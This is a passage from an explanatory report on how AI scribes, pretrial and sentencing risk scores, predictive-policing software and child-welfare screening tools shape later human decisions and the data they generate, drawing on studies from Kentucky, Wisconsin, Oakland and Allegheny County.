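A Jay Holmgren and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), studied 1,565 doctors, 698 of whom used AI scribes. TechTarget's *Study: AI scribes boost physician productivity, increase revenue* reports that users billed 5.8 percent more relative value units, which Medicare uses to calculate doctors' payments. The increase was worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. Users also had 2.8 percent more visits, which would explain about half the increase if the extra visits were typical. The rest would have to come from higher billing per visit. Holmgren told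 UCSF it was still unclear whether doctors were providing more services or coding differently. The users were volunteers at a single health system. Another system gained $1,004 per provider a month, about four times as much, according to a Peterson Health Technology Institute report that Bruce (2026) describes in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*.

Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI-enabled scribing* looked at six health systems. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at high levels rose by roughly 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established patients, according to HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*. AI scribes cannot explain all of the increase, because the period began years before they were common and included a major 2021 revision of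 the rules for coding office visits. Trilliant says the causes are not clearly understood.

In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, Allison Oakes, Trilliant's research chief, suggests that doctors used to bill too little, perhaps because their notes were incomplete or because they feared breaking the False Claims Act, the law against overcharging the government. If she is right, AI scribes are recording work that doctors already did but didn't bill for.

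Other evidence suggests that payment shapes the notes. University of Minnesota researchers argue that vendors often market scribes as a route to "higher-intensity billing", according to Awesome Capital's *AI scribes boost physician RVUs* (2026). HLTH (2026) reports that one vendor advertises about $13,000 a year in recovered revenue per clinician, and that some products search a patient's whole chart for billable diagnoses that a doctor mentioned but never listed. According to HCC Buddy, Blue Health Intelligence, part of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association of insurers, estimates that more intensive coding accounts for about a fifth of a 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024. This does not show that scribes were responsible.

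Both accounts can be true of the same note. A patient may have mild anaemia that her doctor mentioned in passing, and it may be on her list of diagnoses only because listing it brings in money. UCSF found no rise in refused claims, but insurers check claims against the note, so they are unlikely to refuse one if the note supports the code. Comparing notes with recordings of the visits, and checking whether anyone treated the extra diagnoses, would be more informative.

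These additions also give the next doctor more to read. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study in which scribes modestly reduced writing time while notes grew longer. The next doctor may spend part of a short appointment on the anaemia, or may stop reading the list. The bills also become data, which matters wherever an institution uses cost to measure need.

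### Whether later decisions change

Researchers know much more about how people produce these notes than about what later readers do with them. Bruff said that care records now contain AI errors, but that nobody yet understands what this means when a court or council relies on those records. Councils mostly evaluate the tools by how much time they save, because many bought them to cope with a shortage of staff and money. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) reports that safety researchers worry future doctors in American clinics will rely on uncorrected notes, but it gives no count of decisions that went wrong this way.

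An experiment could fill part of the gap. Researchers could show care managers one summary, chosen at random, from each of Rickman's pairs and ask how much support the person needs and how soon. They could also summarise one conversation under two templates and compare the questions managers would ask at the next visit.

Studying real decisions would be harder. Someone would have to keep the recordings, with consent, and compare them with the notes and with what the council did months later. They would also need to know which notes AI had drafted. The Ada Lovelace researchers want records to show this more clearly, so that a judge can decide how much weight to give them. This would also help anyone who later builds a child-welfare risk score from the same files.

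## Risk scores in bail and sentencing decisions

Researchers have traced risk scores to the bail and sentencing decisions that American judges made after seeing them. Nobody has yet traced an AI-drafted care note to a later reader's decision in this way. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Most of these tools are checklists, with points that statisticians derived from past cases. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, identifies only one tool in use that relied on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Checklists are easier to study than language models because researchers can work out exactly what information the judge received.

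### The Public Safety Assessment

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides within a few minutes whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can accept a signed promise to return to court, or can set money bail, and people who cannot pay it stay in jail. More than 40 counties have given their judges a tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for this decision (Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

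*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the three scores that make up the PSA. One rates the risk that the person will fail to appear in court and another the risk of new criminal activity, both from 1 to 6. The third is a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. Court staff calculate all three from nine factors covering the person's age and criminal history, mainly past convictions and missed court dates. Race and gender are not among the inputs.

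A separate set of rules, the Decision Making Framework, combines the scores with other considerations and produces a recommendation, which the judge may ignore. The scores come from data on past cases, but whoever writes the framework has to decide whether a score of 4 for failure to appear is a good enough reason for cash bail, because no data can settle that question.

The scores themselves are moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an analysis of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, which found values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They answer a narrow question: how likely is this person to miss court or face a new arrest? (Arrests also depend on where police look, so even this is not quite a forecast of crime.)

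Besides considering how risky a defendant is, a judge has to decide whether the risk justifies jail before trial. Jail takes away the freedom of someone who has not been convicted, makes it harder for them to prepare a defence and can make them lose their job. It also makes a conviction more likely, because people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. McKay describes Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even if a perfect tool had put his risk at 30 percent, the judge would still have had to decide whether that justified jailing him.

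### An experiment on the weight people give to risk

Suppose a judge starts jailing more people after her court adopts a risk score. She may have learned that some defendants are riskier than she had thought, or she may see their risk as she did before but now give it more weight. Only the second would change the question she is trying to answer, but court records look the same in both cases.

Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, ran an experiment to tell them apart. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed responses from the 2,140 who passed attention and comprehension checks. In the bail task, 1,040 people read short profiles of felony defendants, whom they could release or detain. In the loan task, 1,100 people read about applicants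 for a government home-improvement loan. The instructions explained the competing aims in each setting, such as protecting defendants' liberty or helping people on low incomes.

Within each task, a random half of the participants also saw a computer's estimate of the risk, given in steps of ten percent and without a recommendation. Three quarters of the participants made yes-or-no decisions about 30 people, while the other quarter only estimated the risk for 40 people. Green and Chen kept these groups separate because asking the deciders for an estimate would have made them think about risk whether or not they saw the computer's estimate. They then used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the risk the deciders had perceived, with separate averages for participants who saw the computer's estimate and those who did not.

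| | Bail, no score | Bail, with score | Loans, no score | Loans, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Quality of estimates (0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Detained or rejected | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |

The score improved people's estimates in both tasks. In the loan task it also cut the average estimate by 14 percentage points, yet people rejected about as many applicants as before. To find out why, Green and Chen fitted a model of the odds that someone would detain a defendant or reject an applicant:

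log-odds = a + b × risk + c × shown + d × (risk × shown)

Here "risk" is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and "shown" is 1 for people who saw the score and 0 for everyone else. If the score changed only people's estimates of risk, c and d would both be zero, because two people who perceived the same risk would make the same decision whether or not they saw the score.

In the bail task, c was −1.14 and d was 0.27, so people who saw the score responded more strongly to differences in risk. Seeing the score made detention less likely when perceived risk was below about 42 percent and more likely when it was above. At a perceived risk of 60 percent, it raised the likelihood of detention by 8.7 percentage points. In the loan task, seeing the score made people more cautious at every level of risk. When perceived risk was 30 percent, people who saw the score rejected 18.8 percent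 of applicants, compared with 8.7 percent for people who did not.

Green and Chen also simulated what would have happened if the score had changed only people's estimates of risk. Loan rejections would have fallen from 22.2 to 14.9 percent, but because the score also made people more cautious, they came to 23.2 percent. In the bail task, the score led people to give risk more weight, which lowered detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants. The reduction was smaller for Black defendants because people rated their risk higher, and the gap between the two groups widened from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

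The participants seem not to have noticed. Afterwards, those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. If a court surveyed its judges about a new score, their answers might therefore be sincere but misleading.

The method assumes that the deciders perceived the same risk as the people who gave estimates, and they may not have. The estimators could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy, so they had reason to follow the computer closely. If the deciders in the loan task paid less attention to its low figures, they would have gone on rejecting as many applicants as before, and this would have appeared as caution in the model. The bail result could also be partly an artefact. Without a score to guide them, people's estimates probably varied more, so the average would have been a poorer guide to what each decider thought, and decisions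 would have looked less tied to risk than they were. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a related explanation, that the score made people more confident in their estimates. Their study is still the most direct evidence that a score can change which considerations count, but they had to infer the weight people gave to risk.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Imai and colleagues tested the PSA on real hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting history only if the number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job, family and time in the area.

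The first year produced 1,891 cases. Judges released people on a signature in 705 of the 948 cases with the printout (74.4 percent) and 705 of the 943 without it (74.8 percent). They set cash bail of $1,000 or more in 113 cases with the printout and 106 without it. There were hints that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, but the data were preliminary. Later analyses of the trial, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found no significant difference in how often judges wrongly released or wrongly restricted people, and this held across gender and race.

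When the judges saw the PSA's recommendation, they followed it about 70 percent of the time. They released about three quarters of people on a signature anyway and would often have agreed with the recommendation without seeing it, so the 70 percent figure is not evidence that they deferred to it.

The trial is good evidence about whether seeing a printout changes a judge's decision in that case, but weaker evidence about whether working with scores changes how a judge thinks. The researchers randomised cases rather than judges, so the same judge would see a score in one hearing and none in the next. If months of reading PSA printouts had led her to think more about risk in every case, her decisions would have changed in both groups, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the change.

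### What Kentucky changed in 2011

From March 2011, Kentucky scored defendants with a twelve-question checklist. A pending case added seven points, past misdemeanour convictions two, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse two, so a defendant with only those three would score 11. Totals up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 to 24 as high. Court officers told the judge only the risk level, usually in a short phone call.

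Risk levels seem to have hidden differences between defendants that their point scores showed. Albright found that judges were about equally lenient to defendants with 6 points and with 13, who were in the same risk level. But after June 2011, defendants just inside the low level were 9.9 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just inside the moderate level, although their scores were nearly the same.

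That June a new state law recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, and required judges to consider the risk level. It did not change how officers calculated the scores. About 90 percent of cases fell into the two lower categories, but judges had been releasing only about a third of defendants without money bail. Recommending release for scores below 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The legislature chose scores below 14, which asked for far more leniency on the same predictions. Hill describes this kind of power over thresholds, although here an elected legislature used it openly.

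Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, among low- and moderate-risk defendants. It did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Some of the increase might have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law required them to consider them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80 percent of cases, and that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off. Judges had rarely been lenient to these defendants, so the increase was roughly five or six percentage points.

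Why would a recommendation matter if it gave judges no new information about the defendant? Albright's answer is blame. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. When she jails someone who would have come back to court, nobody can. In Albright's model she sets money bail if

chance of misconduct × blame for a bad release > chance of detention × cost of detaining

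A recommendation to release a defendant reduces the blame a judge faces for doing so, because she can point to the legislature. She therefore releases more people, even though her view of their risk hasn't changed.

The results fit this account, but court records don't show why judges decided as they did. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought a legislature was entitled to set bail policy. Others may have agreed because it was slightly easier, although they could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the phone.

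The effect did not last. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, which covers more than a million Kentucky cases, found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released before trial, perhaps because many of those released without bail could have paid it. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The Intercept (2020) reported that release without bail went up by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet. Albright's data end in June 2013, so the two studies are compatible. The recommendation had a substantial effect at first, and judges later followed it less often.

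### Judges who ignore scores or use them selectively

Some judges never adopt a score. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) studies judges in Pennsylvania who, at sentencing, ignored a tool for predicting reoffending. Green and Chen cite ethnographic research in which judges resisted such tools because they disliked the idea that software might replace or monitor them. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* found that judges' use of risk scores in sentencing varied widely and that judges were divided when surveyed. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

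Judges who override a score may be considering things it leaves out, for better or worse. Stevenson and Doleac's later research on Virginia, as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges departed from the tool's advice in predictable ways. A defendant's age, marital status and employment were linked to more lenient sentences than the tool advised, while Black defendants received longer ones. In Kentucky, judges set aside lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, according to Albright's slides on an earlier version of the research.

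In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025), judges from four large courts described citing scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who wants to jail someone can cite a high score and leave out a low one. A score may therefore appear in her reasons even if it had no influence on her decision, and an appeal court or researcher who read those reasons could easily conclude that risk had decided the case.

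### Laboratory and courtroom compared

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have so far changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. They rely heavily on the Wisconsin trial and also cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which the tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37 percent. They call this reduction small, but it would lower an incarceration rate of 50 percent to about 39 percent. A better reason to discount it is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Their review was not a systematic search, as they acknowledge, and it does not cite Albright's study or Green and Chen's experiment on the weight given to risk. Albright's early results for Kentucky are hard to call modest, although the later decline supports the review's general point.

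The laboratory and courtroom results may also differ less than they appear to. In the bail experiment, seeing the score reduced detention by only 2.4 percentage points on average, because detention rose in high-risk cases, partly offsetting a larger fall in low-risk ones. The Wisconsin trial could easily have missed a change of that size, since its case counts give a margin of error of about four points either way on the difference in signature releases.

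Judges may respond less to risk scores than online workers do. Green and Chen's participants knew only a handful of facts about each defendant, so the score stood out. A judge also has a police account, lawyers in the room and habits from thousands of earlier hearings. Still, in an earlier experiment that Green and Chen describe, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions, and seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The experiment could not show whether the assessment changed the judges' estimates of risk or how much weight they gave to risk.

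Even without a score, judges probably do not strike the careful balance that the law describes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with only two factors best described most participants' bail decisions. If a judge already thinks mainly about risk and the prosecutor's view, there is little else for a risk score to displace. Green and Chen similarly suggest that their two tasks had different results because people may expect to think about risk when they set bail but not when they hand out government aid. If so, scores would change the question most in decisions where people had not previously thought much about risk, such as who gets a loan or a place in a support programme.

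The length of exposure also matters, but the direction of its effect is unclear. Participants in the experiment worked for about 19 minutes with a score that was new to them, and the novelty may have led them to give it more attention than they would have after a year. The decline in Kentucky fits that explanation, but the judges there had formed their habits before the law and could go back to them. A judge who has never set bail without a score has no such habits, and none of these studies reports separately on such judges.

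Mechanical Turk workers also faced no blame for releasing the wrong person. A judge who expects blame for a bad release already has a strong reason to be cautious, so a high score may add little, while a lenient recommendation influences her only as long as she trusts it to protect her from blame. Unlike the inspectors in the hypothetical housing office, Kentucky's judges could override the recommendation with almost no effort or penalty. Judges might follow the score more closely than those in Wisconsin or Kentucky did if their court required written reasons for every departure or published each judge's override rate.

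### Which steps the evidence reaches

The court studies firmly establish entry, since risk scores reached judges through a printout in Wisconsin and a phone call in Kentucky. The Kentucky evidence also shows deference, at least for a few years, because judges treated nearly identical defendants differently depending on the label and the recommendation. If Albright is right about blame, it shows adaptation as well, because the law changed the consequences a judge would face for a mistake.

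The evidence that risk scores change the question people ask comes from laboratory studies, and it is partial because participants gave risk more weight without necessarily dropping other considerations. To look for this change in court, researchers could compare transcripts of bail hearings from before and after the court began using scores, counting how often anyone mentioned the defendant's job, children or ability to prepare a defence. They could also give scores to some judges and not others, which would reveal changes in a judge's general approach that the Wisconsin design would miss.

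A judge's decision could affect the data used to build the next risk score, but none of these studies traces that effect. Nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have missed a court date, so the designers of a new tool learn only about the people whom judges released. If judges follow a tool's recommendations, those recommendations help determine who is released and therefore whose outcomes the designers can observe.

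## Policing and child-welfare predictions that shape their own data

Bail decisions hide some outcomes from the designers of the next risk score. Other decisions add outcomes to the data or change them. Police record more crime in the places they patrol, and a family that gets help may avoid a predicted crisis. If an institution trains its next model on such records without accounting for its own effect on them, the records can seem to confirm a prediction that helped produce them, or make a serious risk look small.

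### Drug crime in Oakland

In predictive policing, software forecasts where crime will occur and the police send patrols there. PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, published its algorithm, so outsiders could test it. The algorithm treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, in that each recorded crime raises the predicted rate in the same area for a while. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes.

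In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran this algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records. To estimate drug crime without police data, they applied a national health survey to a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. But the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

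For each day of 2011, the algorithm selected areas for extra policing, mostly those that already appeared most often in police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. Up to this point, the algorithm was only repeating a pattern in old data, without feedback.

Lum and Isaac then simulated feedback by assuming that police would record 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. They added these extra incidents to the data used for the following days' forecasts, and the gap between the predicted crime rate in the targeted areas and the rate elsewhere kept growing. No patrol in Oakland followed these forecasts, so the simulation shows only how a feedback loop could work. The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use predictions PredPol had made for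 a police force, and that independent reviews are rare because vendors have not released their raw data.

### Two districts with equal crime

A smaller example shows what causes the feedback. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but past records list 60 incidents in North and 40 in South. The police have one patrol, which records one incident a day wherever it goes, and nothing else enters the records.

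If the patrol goes each day to the district with more records, it will always go to North. After 100 days, North has 160 recorded incidents and South still has 40. An analyst who checked the forecasts against later records would find no errors, because every incident added was in North. The records would be the same even if South had twice as much crime as North.

The police could instead split the patrol's days in proportion to the records. Over 100 days, the patrol would spend about 60 days in North and 40 in South, and the records would reach 120 and 80. The false gap would stop growing in percentage terms, but it wouldn't shrink.

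To remove the gap, the police have to correct for where the patrol went. The simplest way is to divide incidents by days of patrol. North's 60 incidents in 60 days and South's 40 in 40 days both come to one a day, so the districts are equal. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proposes filtering the data before they reach the software. Each new incident stays in the data with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to the other district. In the first 100 days, the police would keep about 40 percent of North's 60 new incidents and 60 percent of South's 40, which is 24 from each. As equal numbers accumulate from both districts, the old gap matters less.

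| How the police use the records | North and South after 100 days | North's share | North and South after 1,000 days | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every patrol goes to the district with more records | 160 and 40 | 80% | 1,060 and 40 | 96% |
| Patrols split in proportion to the records | 120 and 80 | 60% | 660 and 440 | 60% |
| Proportional split, corrected for patrol presence | about 84 and 64 | 57% | about 308 and 288 | 52% |

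The correction works only if some patrols go to both districts. With every patrol in North, there are no observations from South to adjust.

Ensign and colleagues model the proportional rule with an urn. The urn starts with 60 red balls for North and 40 black balls for South. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the patrol to the matching district. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour. When the two districts have equal crime, North's long-run share of the balls follows a Beta(60, 40) distribution. The average is 60 percent, and 95 percent of the time the share ends up between about 50 and 69 percent. With only 6 and 4 balls at the start, that range would be about 30 to 86 percent. The starting records and early luck determine the final split, and the true crime rates don't affect it.

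If the crime rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. When a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11 percent chance in the other, Ensign and colleagues prove that the second district's share eventually approaches 100 percent. Each visit there adds slightly more to the records on average, which brings more visits. But the shift can be so slow that a police force would probably replace the software before the split reached two to one. Starting from 50 balls of each colour, the same model would need on average about 7,000 more recorded crimes to reach 60:40, and about 150,000 to reach two to one.

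This happens faster when the areas differ more and when old records are dropped sooner. In a simulation based on Oakland's figures, in which old records gradually dropped out, the urn model moved towards sending every patrol to the busiest area within 1,000 days. The estimated drug-use rates would have justified sending 57 percent of patrols there and the rest to the second-busiest area.

### Crimes that the public reports

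A serious objection to the simulations is that much of the data in real police records comes from calls to the police, which do not depend on where a model sent a patrol. In the two-district example, if residents of North and South reported crime equally often, their calls would add equal numbers to both districts' records, and the 60:40 gap would gradually close.

Ensign and colleagues correctly conclude that public reports reduce the runaway effect but cannot remove it entirely. By their formula, however, the reduction can be large. If reports and patrol observations count equally and both reflect true crime rates, the district with the 11 percent rate ends up with 53.6 percent of patrols. Its correct share is 52.4 percent, and without public reports it would get 100 percent. For Oakland's two busiest areas, the formula gives the busier one about 60 percent of patrols instead of 57, an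 error too small to be a runaway loop. Public reports may help less with PredPol's actual algorithm than with the urn model, since the algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback when Ensign and colleagues simulated it with many reports included.

All of this assumes that the public reports crime evenly. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that reporting also varies between neighbourhoods and over time. If people in South trust the police less and call half as often, a model trained only on calls will place two thirds of the crime in North. Correcting for patrols would not help, because patrols did not cause the difference in calls.

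The strength of the feedback also depends on the type of crime. Burglary victims often have a reason to call the police, but police usually have to discover drug possession themselves. Possession made up about 65 percent of the incidents in the Oakland data. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because they could compare the police records with a health survey, but critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. The simulation is therefore most convincing for offences that police discover themselves, and it probably exaggerates the feedback for burglary or car theft.

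### Stable models and optimal models

Patrols may also deter crime, in which case forecasting crime in North would help make the forecast wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a theory that covers both cases. In ordinary machine learning, developers fit a model to data from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, because the data depend on which model people are using. In one of their examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

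They then distinguish a stable model from an optimal one:

stable: θ_S = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_S)

optimal: θ_O = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is a case together with its outcome, ℓ is the model's error on that case, and "argmin" picks the parameters with the lowest average error. A stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest average error when each candidate is tested on the data its own use would produce.

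Their coin-flipping example, retold here with loans, shows the difference. Suppose 60 percent of a group of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no risk, and every 10 points of predicted risk add 2 points to the default rate because the bank charges more interest. The bank first predicts 70 percent, and 74 percent default. It retrains its model and predicts 74 percent, and 74.8 percent default. The predictions soon settle at 75 percent, which matches the actual default rate, so this model is stable. But a model that predicted 83 percent would have a lower average squared error (0.183 compared with 0.188), even though only 77 percent of borrowers would default. Overstating the risk pushes more people into default, and outcomes are easier to predict when they are closer to certain.

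"Optimal" here therefore means optimal for the bank's error score. Borrowers would do best if the bank predicted no risk at all, but the bank would then have a terrible score. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the related point that a model can shape outcomes while its predictions remain practically indistinguishable from the true outcomes, and raises the question of whether such predictions are valuable. An accuracy audit of the stable model would find nothing wrong and would not reveal that the bank's interest rates had caused a fifth of the defaults.

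Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. The error curve must bend upwards around its lowest point by at least γ, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. Retraining settles on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If the error also varies smoothly with the data, the stable model is close to the optimal one and gets closer as ε shrinks.

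When a model's predictions change the data too much, retraining may never settle on a stable model. For example, an app might show every driver that a road is clear, so they all take it and jam it. The next day the app predicts a jam, everyone stays away and the road is clear again. In a similar example from Perdomo and colleagues, the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Even when retraining settles, the stable model can be wrong. If the police in the two-district example retrained only on each month's new records and sent every patrol to the predicted hotspot, "all the crime is in North" would be a stable model. If the starting records had been 40 and 60, "all the crime is in South" would have been stable too. The condition fails here because, near a tie, a single extra record can redirect every patrol.

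### Families who look low-risk because they got help

Child-welfare agencies often act to prevent the outcome a model predicts. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, the tool searches administrative records and gives a score, and a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the case for investigation. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, so screeners have discretion mainly over reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use.

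The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says on its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page that the score estimates the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. In a 2024 paper, the department describes the target more exactly, as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home in that time. Officials decide on removal, usually after an investigation, so a child who suffers harm that nobody investigates would not be counted.

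The county's earlier decisions can also change the outcome itself. Suppose a mother loses her job and starts drinking, and a neighbour calls the hotline. The county investigates, gets her into treatment and finds her child a nursery place, and two years later nobody has called again. A model trained on her record will associate job loss and drinking with a good outcome, although she may have had that outcome only because she got help.

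Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, a study that mainly tests whether language models notice this problem, call it decision dependency. They contrast two quantities:

E[Y | X] = the average recorded outcome for families with features X

E[Y(0) | X] = the average outcome for the same families if the county had screened them all out

Suppose 100 families have the features X, and Y is whether someone reports the family again. The county helped 80 of them, and 8 of those had another report. It screened out the other 20, and 10 of those had another report. The recorded rate, E[Y | X], is 18 percent. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the risk without help, E[Y(0) | X], is 50 percent. A screener deciding whether a family can safely go without help needs the 50 percent figure, but a model trained on all the records would estimate 18 percent.

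If the county trusted the lower figure and screened out all 100 families, about 50 of them would have another report. The next model would rate such families as high-risk, the county would help them, and the model after that would rate them as low-risk again. Errors can swing back and forth this way, like the traffic app's, and families go without help when the model underestimates their risk.

The remedy is to train the model only on cases that the county screened out, or to weight those cases so that they represent everyone. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that a predictor of what would happen without a decision tool can, under certain conditions, stay the same when retrained, even though it does not have the lowest error once the tool is in use. The screener needs a different prediction, though, because a county without the tool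 would still investigate and help some families.

Zhang and Coston state two assumptions behind the remedy. The county must have screened out some families of every kind, and among families with the same features, those it helped and those it screened out would have faced the same risk without help. The second assumption is hard to meet because the screener heard the call, which is not in the model's data. If the 20 screened-out families were those whose calls sounded least worrying, the true risk for all 100 is above 50 percent.

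Bias can also run the other way, because a family may look more dangerous once an investigation is in its file. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* reports that New York City's risk model counts past involvement with the child-welfare agency even if the agency found no abuse or neglect. This resembles the policing loop, in which earlier attention becomes a reason for more.

Caseworkers' impressions can enter the data in the same way. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) re-examined data from 2,000 cases in Washington State, where caseworkers had filled in a risk checklist that more than 30 states adopted. Among the significant predictors of the caseworker's overall risk rating, the caseworker's rating of how well the main caregiver cooperated with the agency had the largest odds ratio. That rating measures how a parent responded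 to an official, which may have little to do with how safe the child is. The checklist also often disagreed with the caseworkers' notes. In 31.5 percent of cases whose notes described a risk from an unsafe home, the checklist recorded no such risk. Saxena and colleagues say that later algorithms have reused data of this kind, though they do not trace a particular family's rating into a later score.

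### Call screeners who saw the wrong scores

Soon after Allegheny County introduced its tool, a technical fault caused some screeners to see wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether screeners would follow wrong scores in real child-welfare cases. They analysed 11,802 referrals in which screeners had a choice about whether to investigate. Scores ran from 1 to 20, and a score of 18 or more for estimated removal risk gave the case a "mandatory screen-in" label, which meant screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Most of the errors were small, but some changed whether a case got the label.

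The screeners did use the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of cases both before and after they had it, probably because the county had no capacity for more, but they chose different cases. Among cases that should have been labeled mandatory based on the correct score, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Screeners were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong. They investigated 66 percent of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and only about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators later offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases that screeners had sent them, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range. The screeners seem to have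 noticed problems that the displayed score did not reflect.

The screeners were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Families who wrongly received the mandatory label were still investigated more often than the average family, though many of their correct scores were probably just below the threshold. The errors came mostly from database queries that returned zeros, and screeners could see the correct histories in the county's own system. A flaw in the model's target would be harder to catch, because screeners cannot look up what would have happened to a family without help.

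The screeners had also done the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether newer staff would do as well. Transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Wildeman (2026), *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, suggest that workers can continue to exercise independent judgment. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past and did not account for the family's circumstances, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. They did not object in principle to using algorithms.

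Screeners can interrupt this loop by overriding scores. Correcting for decision dependency requires records of high-scoring families whom the county left alone, and there would be almost none if screeners followed every score. Overrides provide some of these records, but the families are not a random sample because screeners have reasons for overriding scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues also did not study a model retrained on these cases.

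### Child-welfare tools in 2025 and 2026

Allegheny County says it still uses its tool. Its Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises a study, commissioned by the county from Stanford researchers, that compared children referred before the tool was introduced with those referred between October 2019 and March 2021. The share of children investigated rose by only 2 percentage points overall, but investigations became less common for low-scoring children and much more common for high-scoring ones. The tool and the policies around it have therefore changed which families the county collects new information about.

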